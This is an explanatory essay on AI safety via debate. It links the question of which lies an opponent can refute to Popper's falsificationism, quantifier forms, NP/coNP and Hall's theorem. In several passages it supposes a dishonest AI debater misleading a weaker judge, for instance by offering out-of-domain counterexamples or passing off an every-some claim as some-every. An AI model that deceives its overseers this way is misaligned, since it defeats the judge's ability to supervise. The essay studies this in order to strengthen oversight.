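# Which claims a counterexample can refute in AI debate: falsification, quantifiers and the burden of proof

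## The debate game and the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge unaided. Two AI debaters argue over a question in front of a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, and training rewards the debater that the judge picks. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Even an expert would find the finished paper very hard to assess, since the agent may have computed hundreds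 of subgroup statistics and written up only the most surprising one.

Irving and colleagues develop the idea of an opponent in steps, starting with tasks a person can demonstrate to a machine. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are ones a person cannot perform but can recognize when they go well. On harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so it would help to train a system to point out flaws. But an alleged flaw may itself be bogus, so someone has to point that out too, and taking this process to its limit leads to an argument between two sides.

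### How a debate runs

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to award the win to whoever "said the most useful true thing". The debates take place during training, and a trained system can then give its answer without one.

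Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer, and the judge is inclined to agree. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's certainty does not end the debate, because a judge who stopped listening any earlier might well have decided wrongly.

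The debaters never list everything that bears on Alaska and Bali. The full case for an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies, usually far too large to show anyone, and a debate follows one branch of it. OpenAI's blog post accompanying *AI safety via debate* (2018) describes the dispute as narrowing to simpler and simpler factual questions until it reaches one that the judge can settle directly. This works only if a debater can win by refuting a single one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has made. (In competitive human debating, a team instead loses credit for every argument it leaves unanswered.) The rule favors whoever is attacking a falsehood, because the liar has to defend every part of the story.

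The rules of the game don't require anyone to lie. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. In experiments, however, researchers often assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one. They call the first debater honest and the second dishonest, whatever the debaters believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) objects to this usage, arguing that lying requires disbelieving what one says. In that paper's experiments, models persuaded judges more often when they defended positions they already held, although their arguments against their own beliefs got higher ratings for quality. But a false statement has the same counterexamples whether or not the debater believes it.

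Later versions of the game give the debaters different roles. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has one AI answer the question and the other dispute the answer. Li and colleagues have Alice break her claim into sub-claims and let Bob choose which to contest. The debaters' rewards are still opposed, but their positions now contradict each other directly, whereas Alaska and Bali were only rival suggestions.

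### The central claim

The debate proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim in the 2018 paper: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it is true, they hope that at the game's equilibria, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. If it is false, the same training would reward lies that the opponent cannot refute.

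The claim also assumes that the debaters are about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. A developer can easily match their strength by using two copies of one model. Equal strength does not make lying and refuting equally hard, though, and the claim is about their relative difficulty.

The 2018 paper supported the claim with thought experiments, theory and one small experiment with images. Researchers have since run many debates with language models, often comparing debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer unopposed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that debate can beat consultancy when the debaters can read a passage hidden from the judge, and that the gains are smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. These results are averages over many questions, so they give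 some reason to think that debate helps but little indication of which lies a debater can refute. Working that out requires looking at what the lie asserts.

### "No input" and "some input"

Suppose two debaters disagree about a computer program. One maintains that no input crashes it. The other maintains that some input does.

"No input crashes this program" is a universal claim: it attributes a property, here that of not causing a crash, to everything in some domain. "Some input crashes this program" is an existential claim, to the effect that at least one thing in the domain has a property. Words such as "every", "no" and "some" are quantifiers. If D stands for the domain, the two claims look like this in logical notation:

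- ∀x ∈ D: x does not crash the program (for every x in D)
- ∃x ∈ D: x crashes the program (there is an x in D)

A witness is a single item that settles a claim once someone presents that item. An input that crashes the program is a witness for the existential claim that some input crashes it. The same input refutes the universal claim that no input does, and in that role it is called a counterexample.

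A universal claim needs to state its domain because an item from outside the domain cannot refute it. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as a set of conditions and a proposition. The claim is true when every input that meets the conditions also makes the proposition true, so a counterexample must meet the conditions and make the proposition false. If the manual restricts a program to dates after 1900, a crash on a date in 1850 does not refute the universal claim, and a debater who offers that date as a counterexample is either mistaken or trying to mislead the judge.

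The size of the domain matters as well. If a function has a finite set of inputs, testing can show that it has no bugs, because one can test every input. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes this point to qualify Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. A judge could easily test all four possible inputs to a function of two true-or-false values, but a function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, which is too many to test.

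Denying a universal claim produces an existential one, and vice versa. For example, if it is false that no input crashes the program, then some input crashes it. The system in *Learning to Disprove* (2026) uses this equivalence to disprove universal conjectures. It negates the conjecture, then prompts a language model to find a concrete example for the resulting existential claim. In the vacation debate, "Alaska is the best destination" is also a universal claim, because it means that no destination is better. Bob's "Bali" is a proposed counterexample to it.

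When two debaters contradict each other over a claim of this kind, one defends a universal statement and the other an existential one. Either debater could be the dishonest one. If some input crashes the program, the dishonest debater says that none does, and the honest debater can refute this by naming that input. If no input crashes the program, the dishonest debater says that one does, and the honest debater cannot refute this with a single example, because showing that one input is harmless doesn't rule out a crash on another. The honest debater must instead prove something general about the program, or ask the opponent to name the input and hope that the judge draws the right conclusion if the opponent fails to.

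### Finding a witness and checking it

Even where a counterexample exists, "easy to refute" can mean either that a debater can easily find it or that the judge can easily confirm it once a debater has presented it.

An extreme case arose on July 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, crediting the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. The conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, held that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant can be reversed by another polynomial map. (The determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point.) The formula fit in one social media post, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. To check it, a mathematician works out the determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and then substitutes three particular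 points, which all land on the same spot. A map that sends three points to one cannot be reversed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and other machine checks appeared on the day of the announcement. Finding the map was harder than checking it. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, notes that brute force was highly unlikely to find it, because more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel at once.

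Faulty programs give a more everyday measure of how hard refutation is. A judge can easily confirm that a program crashes by running it. A wrong output is harder to expose, because somebody has to know the right one. Sinha and colleagues therefore collected 324 incorrect programs from programming contests for which correct solutions were available, so that a script could compare the outputs. The models they tested in early 2025 produced a counterexample for fewer than 9% of the programs. Judging by its contest rating, the best of those models could have solved nearly half of the same problems from scratch. Writing a correct program was thus easier for it than finding a counterexample to an incorrect one, which counts against the assumption that criticism is the easier task.

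Newer models do much better on a comparable task, but the programs differ, so comparing the two sets of figures gives only a rough measure of progress. In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) told twelve models that a program was faulty and asked for a test that would expose the fault. On average, 86.4% of the proposed inputs were valid, meaning inside the domain, and 63.8% made the program fail. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 79.8%. Complete success also required predicting the correct output. The average rate of complete success was 61.3%, and it fell to 49.9% when the models first had to decide whether there was a fault. An honest debater may likewise know that the opponent's claim is false and lack only a counterexample, or it may only suspect that the claim is false.

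The 2018 theory does not account for the computation needed to find a counterexample. As Li and colleagues note, its guarantees hold for debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find any counterexample that exists. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can sometimes easily produce an argument that its opponent would need a lot of computation to refute.

### P, NP and coNP

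Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. It counts an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a proof.

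Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, illustrates NP with the question of whether there are 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. If there are, a list of their names proves it, and the checker only has to look up 44,850 pairs. Finding the list is hard, and according to Fortnow nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. If there is no such group, nobody knows of a comparably short proof of that in general. The opposite question, whether Facebook is free of such groups, is in coNP, and there the same list of names proves that the answer is "no".

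The two claims about the crashing program fit the same pattern if inputs are short and each run finishes quickly. "Does some input crash it?" is a question in NP, and "Is it free of crashes?" is a question in coNP. Questions in P belong to both classes, but a judge who can compute the answer doesn't need debaters.

P equals NP if every problem whose solutions are fast to check is also fast to solve. Whether this is true was still unknown in December 2026, and Fortnow does not expect a proof in his lifetime. Finding solutions can get faster without such a proof. That October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow solving certain logic puzzles must be, but the new algorithm described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) still takes far longer than polynomial time.

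Irving and colleagues use these classes as an analogy for kinds of supervision. A judge who answers alone can handle questions in P. A judge who checks what a single AI puts forward can handle NP, because an AI arguing for "yes" has an incentive to produce the witness. Longer debates reach further up the polynomial hierarchy. With a coNP question, the only possible short evidence counts against the claim, so the AI making the claim has no reason to present it, but a second debater does. An opponent helps most clearly in this case, provided that a counterexample exists, the opponent finds it and the judge recognizes it. The central claim of 2018 is about lies in general, but lies differ in what evidence they give an opponent, which raises the question of which false claims can be refuted with something short enough to show the judge.

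## Popper's asymmetry between verifying and falsifying

The best-known argument that evidence can refute some claims but never prove them comes from Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in German in 1934). Popper wanted to separate empirical science from everything else, including metaphysics, mathematics and pseudo-science. The philosophers of the Vienna Circle held that a statement has meaning only if experience could verify it. Popper objected that experience can never verify a law of nature, so this standard would rule out physics along with metaphysics. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, it would also admit "unicorns exist", which nobody could definitively show to be false. Popper proposed asking instead whether experience could falsify, or refute, a theory.

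Popper's proposal relies on the logical form of universal claims. He writes that they are "never derivable from singular statements, but can be contradicted by singular statements".

### The argument in steps

The claim that nobody now living on Earth is taller than 8 feet covers a finite number of people, so one could in principle replace it with a list of statements about individuals and check each one. Popper calls this numerical universality. He reads laws of physics as strictly universal, meaning that they cover every place and time and no finite list can replace them. His example is that the energy of a harmonic oscillator, an idealized vibrating system, never falls below a certain amount. Popper admits that no argument can show that laws of nature have this unlimited scope, and he adopts the reading as a useful convention.

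Suppose observers have examined a million swans and all were white. Their reports do not entail that all swans are white, because the reports would still be true if one unexamined swan were black. If the domain is infinite, no finite number of such reports can entail that all swans are white.

A single report can contradict the law, however. Popper calls such a report a basic statement. It asserts that something observable is present or happening at a particular place and time, such as a black swan at place k. Logicians call the inference from the report to the falsity of the law modus tollens: if a theory implies a prediction and the prediction is false, then the theory is false. For the swans, the inference runs as follows.

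1. If all swans are white and the bird at k is a swan, then the bird at k is white.
2. The bird at k is not white.
3. So either not all swans are white, or the bird at k is not a swan.
4. The bird at k is a swan.
5. So not all swans are white.

Lines 2 and 4 come from observation, and the rest come from logic. If t is the theory together with the starting conditions, and p is the prediction, the general pattern is ((t → p) ∧ ¬p) → ¬t.

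A white swan at k does not support the law with comparable force. The law implies only that if there is a swan at k, it is white, and a pond with no swans meets that condition. In a note added later, Popper observes that if such conditional statements counted as tests, "All swans are white" would have endless verifications, because most of the world contains no swans. The same would be true of "All swans are black."

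Strictly existential claims, meaning those with no limits of space or time, can be verified but not falsified. One white raven proves that there are white ravens. But no finite set of reports about black ravens, or about places without ravens, rules out a white one somewhere else or at some other time. Popper calls strictly universal and strictly existential claims "unilaterally decidable" because observation can settle each in only one direction. He likes to phrase laws of nature as denials of existence, because that makes clear what would refute them. The conservation of energy, for instance, becomes "There is no perpetual motion machine".

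Scientists do claim that things exist, and Popper discusses the example of hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. All attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory, which helped lead to its discovery. No number of failed searches could have refuted the claim by itself that such an element exists because, as Popper (1983) argues in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, nobody could have known whether the next attempt might succeed. The claim was testable as part of Bohr's theory, which gave some indication of how to find the element.

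Universal form alone does not make a claim falsifiable either. Popper calls a theory falsifiable if at least one possible basic statement contradicts it, whether or not that statement is true. For "All swans are white", his example is the statement that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in a Vienna park on a particular morning in 1934, which never happened. "All human actions are egotistic" is universal too, but no observation contradicts it, since its defender can always suppose a selfish motive behind a generous act. A debater who disputes that claim may be right but can't refute it by showing the judge a counterexample.

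### All-and-some claims

Many claims contain both "every" and "some". J. W. N. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), called them "all-and-some" statements. Watkins, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, worked with an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel, "Every substance is soluble in some solvent":

- ∀x ∃y: x dissolves in y (for every substance x there is a solvent y in which it dissolves)

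To verify this, an investigator would have to test an unlimited number of substances, and to refute it she would need an insoluble one. But "Gold is insoluble" is also a universal claim, about all possible solvents, so however many liquids have failed to dissolve gold, the next one may work. According to Watkins, a failed trial doesn't even show that a substance is insoluble in the liquid just tried. For example, a lump of sugar staying whole in a glass of water doesn't show that sugar is insoluble in water. So if the claim that every substance is soluble is false, a counterexample exists, but no set of observations can prove that it is one.

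"Every human being dies at some time" has the same structure. A woman of 130 does not refute it, since she may die next year. "Every human being dies before the age of 150" is a stronger claim, and one person who reached 150 would refute it.

The limit of 150 years matters because it sets an end to the search for the second item. Watkins compares "Everybody has a mother" with "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere". The claim about mothers includes a physical link at birth, so one could refute it by tracing a person's life back to its beginning and discovering that there was no such link. The claim about soul-mates doesn't specify where or how to find one, so a lifetime of looking in vain does not refute it. Popper makes the same distinction with coins. "Tails comes immediately after every heads" is easy to refute, but "Tails comes sooner or later after every heads" is not, because the tails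 "may, as it were, occur as late as it pleases". He was annoyed with readers who thought he had declared all claims of this form unfalsifiable, when he meant only those with an unbounded "some".

Watkins concluded that unbounded all-and-some claims are meaningful but not empirical. One of his examples is determinism, the doctrine that strict laws govern every event, including those that look lawless. He still thought such doctrines had content. For example, "Every substance has a solvent" contradicts the testable hypothesis that gold is insoluble, so it can steer research away from that hypothesis.

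Hempel (1958) disputed that there is such a class of claims, which are neither empirical nor true or false by definition. One of his examples was the hypothesis in physics that every elementary particle has an antiparticle, which is an all-and-some claim and plainly part of science. Watkins answered in *A Rejoinder to Professor Hempel's Reply* (1958) that this hypothesis, combined with a description of an experimental set-up, had implied that certain events would show up in the cyclotron at Berkeley about once an hour. Watkins seems right that the physicists tested a bounded consequence rather than the unbounded hypothesis itself. Whether the unbounded hypothesis also counts as empirical depends largely on how one defines "empirical".

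### Verdicts that are right only in the limit

Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a finer classification in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), using ideas from mathematical learning theory. Kelly imagines an investigator who receives an endless series of observations, one at a time, and gives a verdict after each. A claim is refutable with certainty if some method always declares it false after finitely many observations when it is false, and never declares it false when it is true. A claim is verifiable with certainty if some method always declares it true after finitely many observations when it is true, and never declares it true when it is false.

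This standard is stricter than Popper's. The claim "There is exactly one black swan" is falsifiable for Popper, because a report of two black swans would contradict it. But if there are no black swans, the claim is false and no finite set of observations will reveal that, even assuming that every swan is eventually observed.

Kelly also considers investigators who may change their verdict and need not know when they have made their last change. A claim is decidable in the limit if some method eventually settles on the right verdict, whether the claim is true or false. The claim that there is exactly one black swan is decidable in this sense. The investigator answers "false" until a black swan appears, then "true", and then "false" for good if a second appears. She changes her verdict at most twice, but while she is answering "true" she can never be sure that a second black swan won't appear.

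"Every substance has a solvent" does not meet even this standard if there are endlessly many substances. The investigator can list the substances and wait at the first until somebody finds a solvent for it, then move on to the next. She answers "false" while she waits and "true" each time she moves. If some substance is insoluble, she stays there and answers "false" forever, which is correct. If every substance has a solvent, she keeps moving and never settles on a verdict. Kelly calls such a claim "refutable in the limit".

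| Claim | Observation is sure to verify it if true | Observation is sure to refute it if false | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a black swan on this pond now | Yes | Yes | Decidable |
| All swans are white | No | Yes | Decidable |
| Some swan is not white | Yes | No | Decidable |
| There is exactly one black swan | No | No | Decidable |
| Every substance has a solvent | No | No | Refutable only |

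Verdicts of this kind are of little help to a debate judge, who must name a winner at the end without knowing whether further evidence would change the verdict.

### Does negation make the asymmetry trivial?

Falsifying a claim also verifies its negation. A black swan refutes "All swans are white" and proves "Some swan is not white". Some critics concluded that falsifying and verifying are the same activity, and that it is therefore pointless to call the universal claim scientific and its negation metaphysical.

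Popper restated this objection in 1983. He accepted all of its premises as "trivially true" but denied that the critics' conclusions follow. One premise is that verifying "There is a perpetual motion machine" is exactly as hard as falsifying "There is none", since both require finding the machine. He had already written in 1934 that universal and existential statements are logically symmetrical, and he added in a later footnote that the asymmetry concerns what singular statements can do. They can refute a universal claim but cannot establish it, and no rewording lets them do both.

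The objection does refute the cruder idea that attacking a claim is generally easier than defending it. As with the crashing program, whoever holds a true existential claim needs only one observation to verify it, whether they are attacking or defending.

### Which assumption is to blame

Experiments rarely test a law by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem wrote, in a passage that Watkins quotes, that a failed prediction reveals at least one error among the propositions behind it but does not reveal where the error lies. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine held similarly that our statements about the world face experience together and not one by one. If a law H yields the prediction p only with the help of further assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, about the instruments for example, then the failure of p gives a weaker conclusion than one might want:

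- From (H ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → p and ¬p, it follows that ¬H ∨ ¬A₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬Aₙ (at least one of them is false).

Even the swan argument has this feature, because line 4 assumes that the bird at k is a swan, and anyone who wants to keep the law can deny that it is.

Popper's own account already includes this difficulty. He writes that modus tollens falsifies the whole system used to derive the prediction, including the starting conditions, except for any parts the prediction did not depend on. He relies on further tests to narrow down which part is to blame. Suppose investigators have explained a well-tested theory by a new, more general hypothesis. If an untested consequence of the new hypothesis then turns out false, they may reasonably blame the hypothesis and keep the older theory. He admits that scientists often rely on instinct here, and that the false assumption may be one nobody thought to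 question. His example is Einstein's revision of the concept of simultaneity.

A stubborn defender of a theory can always blame some other assumption. Popper concedes that logic cannot prevent this and proposes rules of method instead. Investigators may add a hypothesis to rescue a theory only if it makes the theory easier to refute. He accepts Pauli's exclusion principle, the rule that no two electrons can share a quantum state, as such an addition. Investigators may also change a definition, but they must then treat the result as a new theory and test it again.

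This reply concedes that an investigator needs judgment about which assumptions to trust before concluding from a failed prediction that a law is false. How much judgment depends on the claim. When a program crashes, the investigator has to assume little more than that the machine works properly and that the program ought to handle the input. Testing a claim about the effects of a job-training scheme requires further assumptions about the sampling, the measurements and the choice of comparison group, and a dishonest debater could blame any of these for an awkward result.

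### When the counterexample may be wrong

Popper insists that the report of a counterexample may itself be false. Even "Here is a glass of water" goes beyond what anyone sees, because "glass" and "water" stand for things that behave in lawlike ways. Anyone who doubts the report can derive further consequences from it and test those, and this process has no natural end. In practice, investigators stop at statements that are especially easy to test and on which they are likely to agree. In Popper's view, experience may prompt the decision to accept such a statement, but it cannot justify the statement.

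For this reason he requires more to count a theory as falsified than to call it falsifiable. Investigators should reject the theory only when they have found a reproducible effect that contradicts it and their description of that effect has itself passed tests, so a few stray reports are not enough. The biologist J. H. Woodger asked him how often somebody actually had to reproduce the effect. In some cases, Popper answered, "not even once". If someone reports a family of white ravens at the New York zoo, it is enough that others could go and look. If the birds have since died, there may still be witnesses and documents.

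In 1983 Popper illustrated the problem with an experiment by Ernest Rutherford's students Geiger and Marsden. They shot alpha particles at very thin gold leaf, and roughly one in twenty thousand bounced back. This was astonishing on J. J. Thomson's atomic model, in which positive charge fills the whole atom. Popper points out that the model did not logically rule out such reflections, so the experiment did not strictly prove it false. But the reflections recurred with statistical regularity, and Rutherford and Bohr were satisfied that physics needed another theory.

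Popper used the case to separate two meanings of "falsifiable". In the logical sense, a theory is falsifiable if some possible observation contradicts it. In the practical sense, it would be falsifiable if somebody could conclusively prove it false. He held that scientific theories are falsifiable in the logical sense but never in the practical one, and he complained that "an entire literature" rested on confusing the two.

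One counterexample refutes a universal claim in the logical sense that if the report of it is correct, the claim is false. A judge still has to decide whether the report is correct. Popper's advice to stop at whatever is easiest to test fits debate, which is meant to narrow to a question the judge can settle. A judge who can rerun the program is better placed to settle whether it crashed than one who has only a debater's stray report.

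### Probability statements exclude nothing

Statements of probability gave Popper the most trouble, and he wrote that they must look like "a fatal blow" to his ideas about method. Suppose a coin lands heads 100 times in a row. If the coin is fair, the probability of this is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. Because that probability is not zero, the result does not contradict the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and neither would a longer run. Popper traced the problem partly to the unbounded "some". The hypothesis implies that after every toss, some later toss will land tails, but it does not limit how much later.

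Physicists nevertheless often reject probability hypotheses. To explain how, Popper adds another rule of method, that investigators should neglect extreme improbabilities. For example, all the molecules in a small volume of gas might briefly gather in one part of it. But no physicist could make this happen at will, and one who saw it could not rule out an observational error. If departures from the expected result are systematic and anyone can reproduce them, investigators should count the hypothesis as falsified.

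The rule sets no threshold for how improbable a result must be to count as a refutation. Popper argues that this matters little in physics, where the number of molecules is so large that changing the threshold even by a factor of ten hardly affects which measurements count as acceptable. It can matter a great deal with a few hundred survey responses. In both cases refutation depends on an agreed threshold, and two debaters who disagree about a proportion will also need to agree on one.

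### From unlimited domains to the cost of checking

In the preface to the English edition, Popper wrote that people should try as hard as they can to refute their own theories, but that others will "fortunately" supply the criticism if they fail to. The second debater has much the same job as these critics. This likeness is not evidence that the idea of AI debate came from Popper's philosophy. Irving and colleagues drew their theoretical argument from complexity theory, and they do not present the central claim as a version of his asymmetry.

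His argument also fits debate less closely than the swans suggest, because it is about unlimited domains. Debaters mostly argue about finite ones, such as the possible inputs of a program or the rows of a dataset. Popper would call a universal claim about these numerically universal. If the domain D has n members, the claim is just a long conjunction:

- "∀x ∈ D: P(x)" is equivalent to "P(x₁) ∧ P(x₂) ∧ … ∧ P(xₙ)".

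A judge with enough time could verify a universal claim about n cases, as well as refute it, by checking every case. The logical asymmetry then disappears, but verifying and refuting still differ in how many checks they take. The judge can refute a false claim by checking one counterexample, while verifying a true one takes n checks. For a claim about every input to a function of two 64-bit numbers, verification would take about 10²² years at a billion checks per second. The reverse holds for an existential claim, which one check can verify but only n checks can refute.

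These figures leave out the work of finding the counterexample. Popper did not need to count that work, because he asked only whether some possible observation contradicts a theory. He says explicitly that a falsifiable theory may be impossible to falsify in practice. If exactly one input crashes a program, "No input crashes this program" is false, and it is falsifiable in his sense even if neither debater ever finds that input.

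The swan example also omits proof. Popper was concerned with what observation can establish about the world. In mathematics, a short proof can establish a universal claim over an infinite domain, even an all-and-some claim such as "for every whole number there is a larger prime". For any number n, multiplying all the primes up to n and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any of those primes, so every prime that divides it is larger than n. A judge can follow this proof in a minute or two without testing any numbers. An honest debater who claims that no input crashes a program may have a proof of this kind, and then does not have to go through the inputs.

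## Sorting claims by what it takes to refute them

Without a proof, the judge has to look at cases, and the number depends on the claim's form, meaning which quantifiers it contains and in what order. Suppose a firm has 20 employees and 20 jobs, and two debaters disagree about who is qualified for what. The personnel records have 400 entries, one for each pairing of an employee with a job, and the judge can look up any of them. The table lists five claim forms and, for each, the number of entries the judge has to look up to confirm a refutation once a debater has presented it.

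| Claim form | Example | What refutes it | Checking cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: P(a) | Dana is qualified to drive the truck | Dana's entry for that job | 1 lookup |
| Universal: ∀x P(x) | Everyone is qualified to drive the truck | One person who is not | 1 lookup |
| Existential: ∃x P(x) | Someone is qualified to drive the truck | All 20 people's entries for that job | 20 lookups |
| Every-some: ∀y ∃x Q(x, y) | For every job, there is someone qualified | One job for which nobody is qualified | 20 lookups |
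| Some-every: ∃x ∀y Q(x, y) | There is someone who is qualified for every job | For each person, one job they are not qualified for | 20 lookups |

A singular claim is about one named item, and a single lookup settles whether it is true or false. For "Dana is qualified", one lookup is enough only because somebody has already assessed her and recorded the result. Without that record, the claim would amount to a universal one, that she meets every requirement of the job, and an opponent would look for one she doesn't meet.

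The universal and existential claims about the truck work like the claims about the crashing program. Watkins called every-some claims "all-and-some" claims. Refuting one in this firm takes only 20 lookups because the list of people who might be qualified is finite, unlike the list of liquids that might dissolve gold.

To refute a some-every claim, a debater has to name, for each person, a job that person isn't qualified for. If someone is qualified for every job (some-every), then every job has someone qualified for it (every-some), but the reverse doesn't follow, since the firm may consist of 20 specialists. A dishonest debater could exploit this by proving an every-some claim and then arguing as if it had proved the some-every claim. For example, it could show that a hospital has a backup system for every kind of power failure, then argue as if one system could handle them all.

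In both these mixed forms, the number of lookups needed to refute the claim depends on how many things "some" ranges over, and the number needed to verify it depends on how many things "every" ranges over. With 20 people and 1,000 jobs, refuting either claim would still take 20 lookups, but verifying it would take 1,000.

### When a false existential claim is cheap to refute

Refuting a false existential claim case by case can take a great deal of work when the domain is large. But it takes little if the domain is small, if the claimant has named an item, or if there is a short proof that no such item exists.

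How small the domain has to be depends on the judge and on what each check involves. A script can test millions of inputs in less time than a doctor needs to read one patient's file. The judge also has to know that the list is complete. If the firm's records omit a 21st employee, checking the other 20 does not refute "Someone is qualified to drive the truck".

If the claimant names Dana as the one who can drive the truck, a single lookup can show that she isn't qualified. Strictly speaking, this refutes only the singular claim about Dana, since somebody else may be qualified. It counts against the original claim that somebody can drive the truck only if the rules hold the claimant to the person named.

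In the image experiment by Irving and colleagues, the honest debater won more often when the dishonest debater had to make such a commitment. The judge was a small neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two debaters, played by a search program, saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. In one version, the dishonest debater won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it had to defend only the existential claim that the image showed some other digit. In the other version, it had to name a particular wrong digit before the first pixel was revealed. With six pixels, the honest debater won 74.4% of the games without this commitment and 88.9% with it. With four pixels, the figures were 59.7% and 85.2%. Part of the improvement may be because the commitment left the judge with only two digits to compare instead of ten. On the other hand,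 the researchers counted an image as a win for the dishonest debater if any of the nine possible lies succeeded.

Most of the lies that still worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The obvious way to show that a 5 is not an 8 is to point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules let debaters reveal only inked pixels. Irving and colleagues think this is probably why those lies succeeded. The counterexample existed and would have been easy to check, but the honest debater had no way to present it.

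### Hall's theorem

"These 20 people can fill these 20 jobs" is an existential claim. It means that some assignment gives each person a different job for which that person is qualified. A debater who has found such an assignment can show it to the judge, who confirms it with 20 lookups. If none exists, showing this by checking every possible assignment is impractical, because there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and checking a billion per second would take 77 years.

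Suppose, however, that Ana, Ben and Carla are qualified only to drive the truck and to run the warehouse. Then at most two of them can get a job they are qualified for, whatever the other 17 people do, which refutes the claim. To confirm this, the judge looks up the three people's entries for the other 18 jobs, 54 in all.

The mathematician Philip Hall proved in 1935 that a refutation of this kind exists whenever the claim is false. For any group of people W, let N(W) be the set of jobs for which at least one member of the group is qualified. Hall's theorem is that everyone can have a suitable job if and only if

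- |N(W)| ≥ |W| for every group W (no group has fewer suitable jobs than members).

The claim clearly fails if some group has too few jobs. The converse is more useful to a debater, because it guarantees that if the claim fails, some group must have too few jobs. The argument goes as follows.

1. Take an assignment that gives suitable jobs to as many people as possible, and suppose that it leaves Ana without one.
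2. List the jobs that Ana is qualified for. Somebody already holds each of them, since otherwise Ana could take it.
3. Add the holders of those jobs to Ana's group, then add the jobs that they are qualified for to the list, then the holders of those, and so on. None of these jobs can be vacant. If one were, a chain of people could each move over by one job and free a job for Ana, and the assignment would not have been the largest possible.
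4. When there is nothing more to add, every job on the list has exactly one holder in the group. The group also contains Ana, so it has one more member than it has suitable jobs.

Confirming that a group of k people has only k − 1 suitable jobs takes k × (21 − k) lookups, which is at most 110, when k is 10 or 11. So if the claim is false, an honest debater can always refute it with about a quarter of the records or less. The steps above also give a fast algorithm for finding such a group. A judge with a computer could run the algorithm without any debaters, but a judge who has to read the records by hand benefits from being shown the right group.

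### Prime numbers and budgets

"This number has a factor", meaning one other than 1 and the number itself, is also an existential claim. If it is true, a debater can prove it by naming a factor, which the judge can check by dividing. If it is false, the number is prime and there is no factor to show. But in 1975 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate, a set of figures that lets a judge quickly confirm that the number is prime.

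Take 229. The certificate consists of the number 6 and the prime factors of 228, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 19. The judge divides 228 by each of the primes 2, 3 and 19, which gives 114, 76 and 12, and works out what certain powers of 6 leave as remainders when divided by 229:

- 6²²⁸ leaves 1.
- 6¹¹⁴ leaves 228, 6⁷⁶ leaves 134 and 6¹² leaves 165.

Dividing 6²²⁸ by 229 leaves a remainder of 1, so the remainders of 6, 6², 6³ and so on repeat in a cycle whose length divides 228. If the cycle were shorter than 228, its length would divide 114, 76 or 12, so 6¹¹⁴, 6⁷⁶ or 6¹² would also leave 1. None of them does, so the cycle contains 228 different remainders. Each can be multiplied by a power of 6 to give a remainder of 1, so none shares a factor greater than 1 with 229. There are only 228 possible remainders other than 0, so the cycle includes every number from 1 to 228, and 229 is prime.

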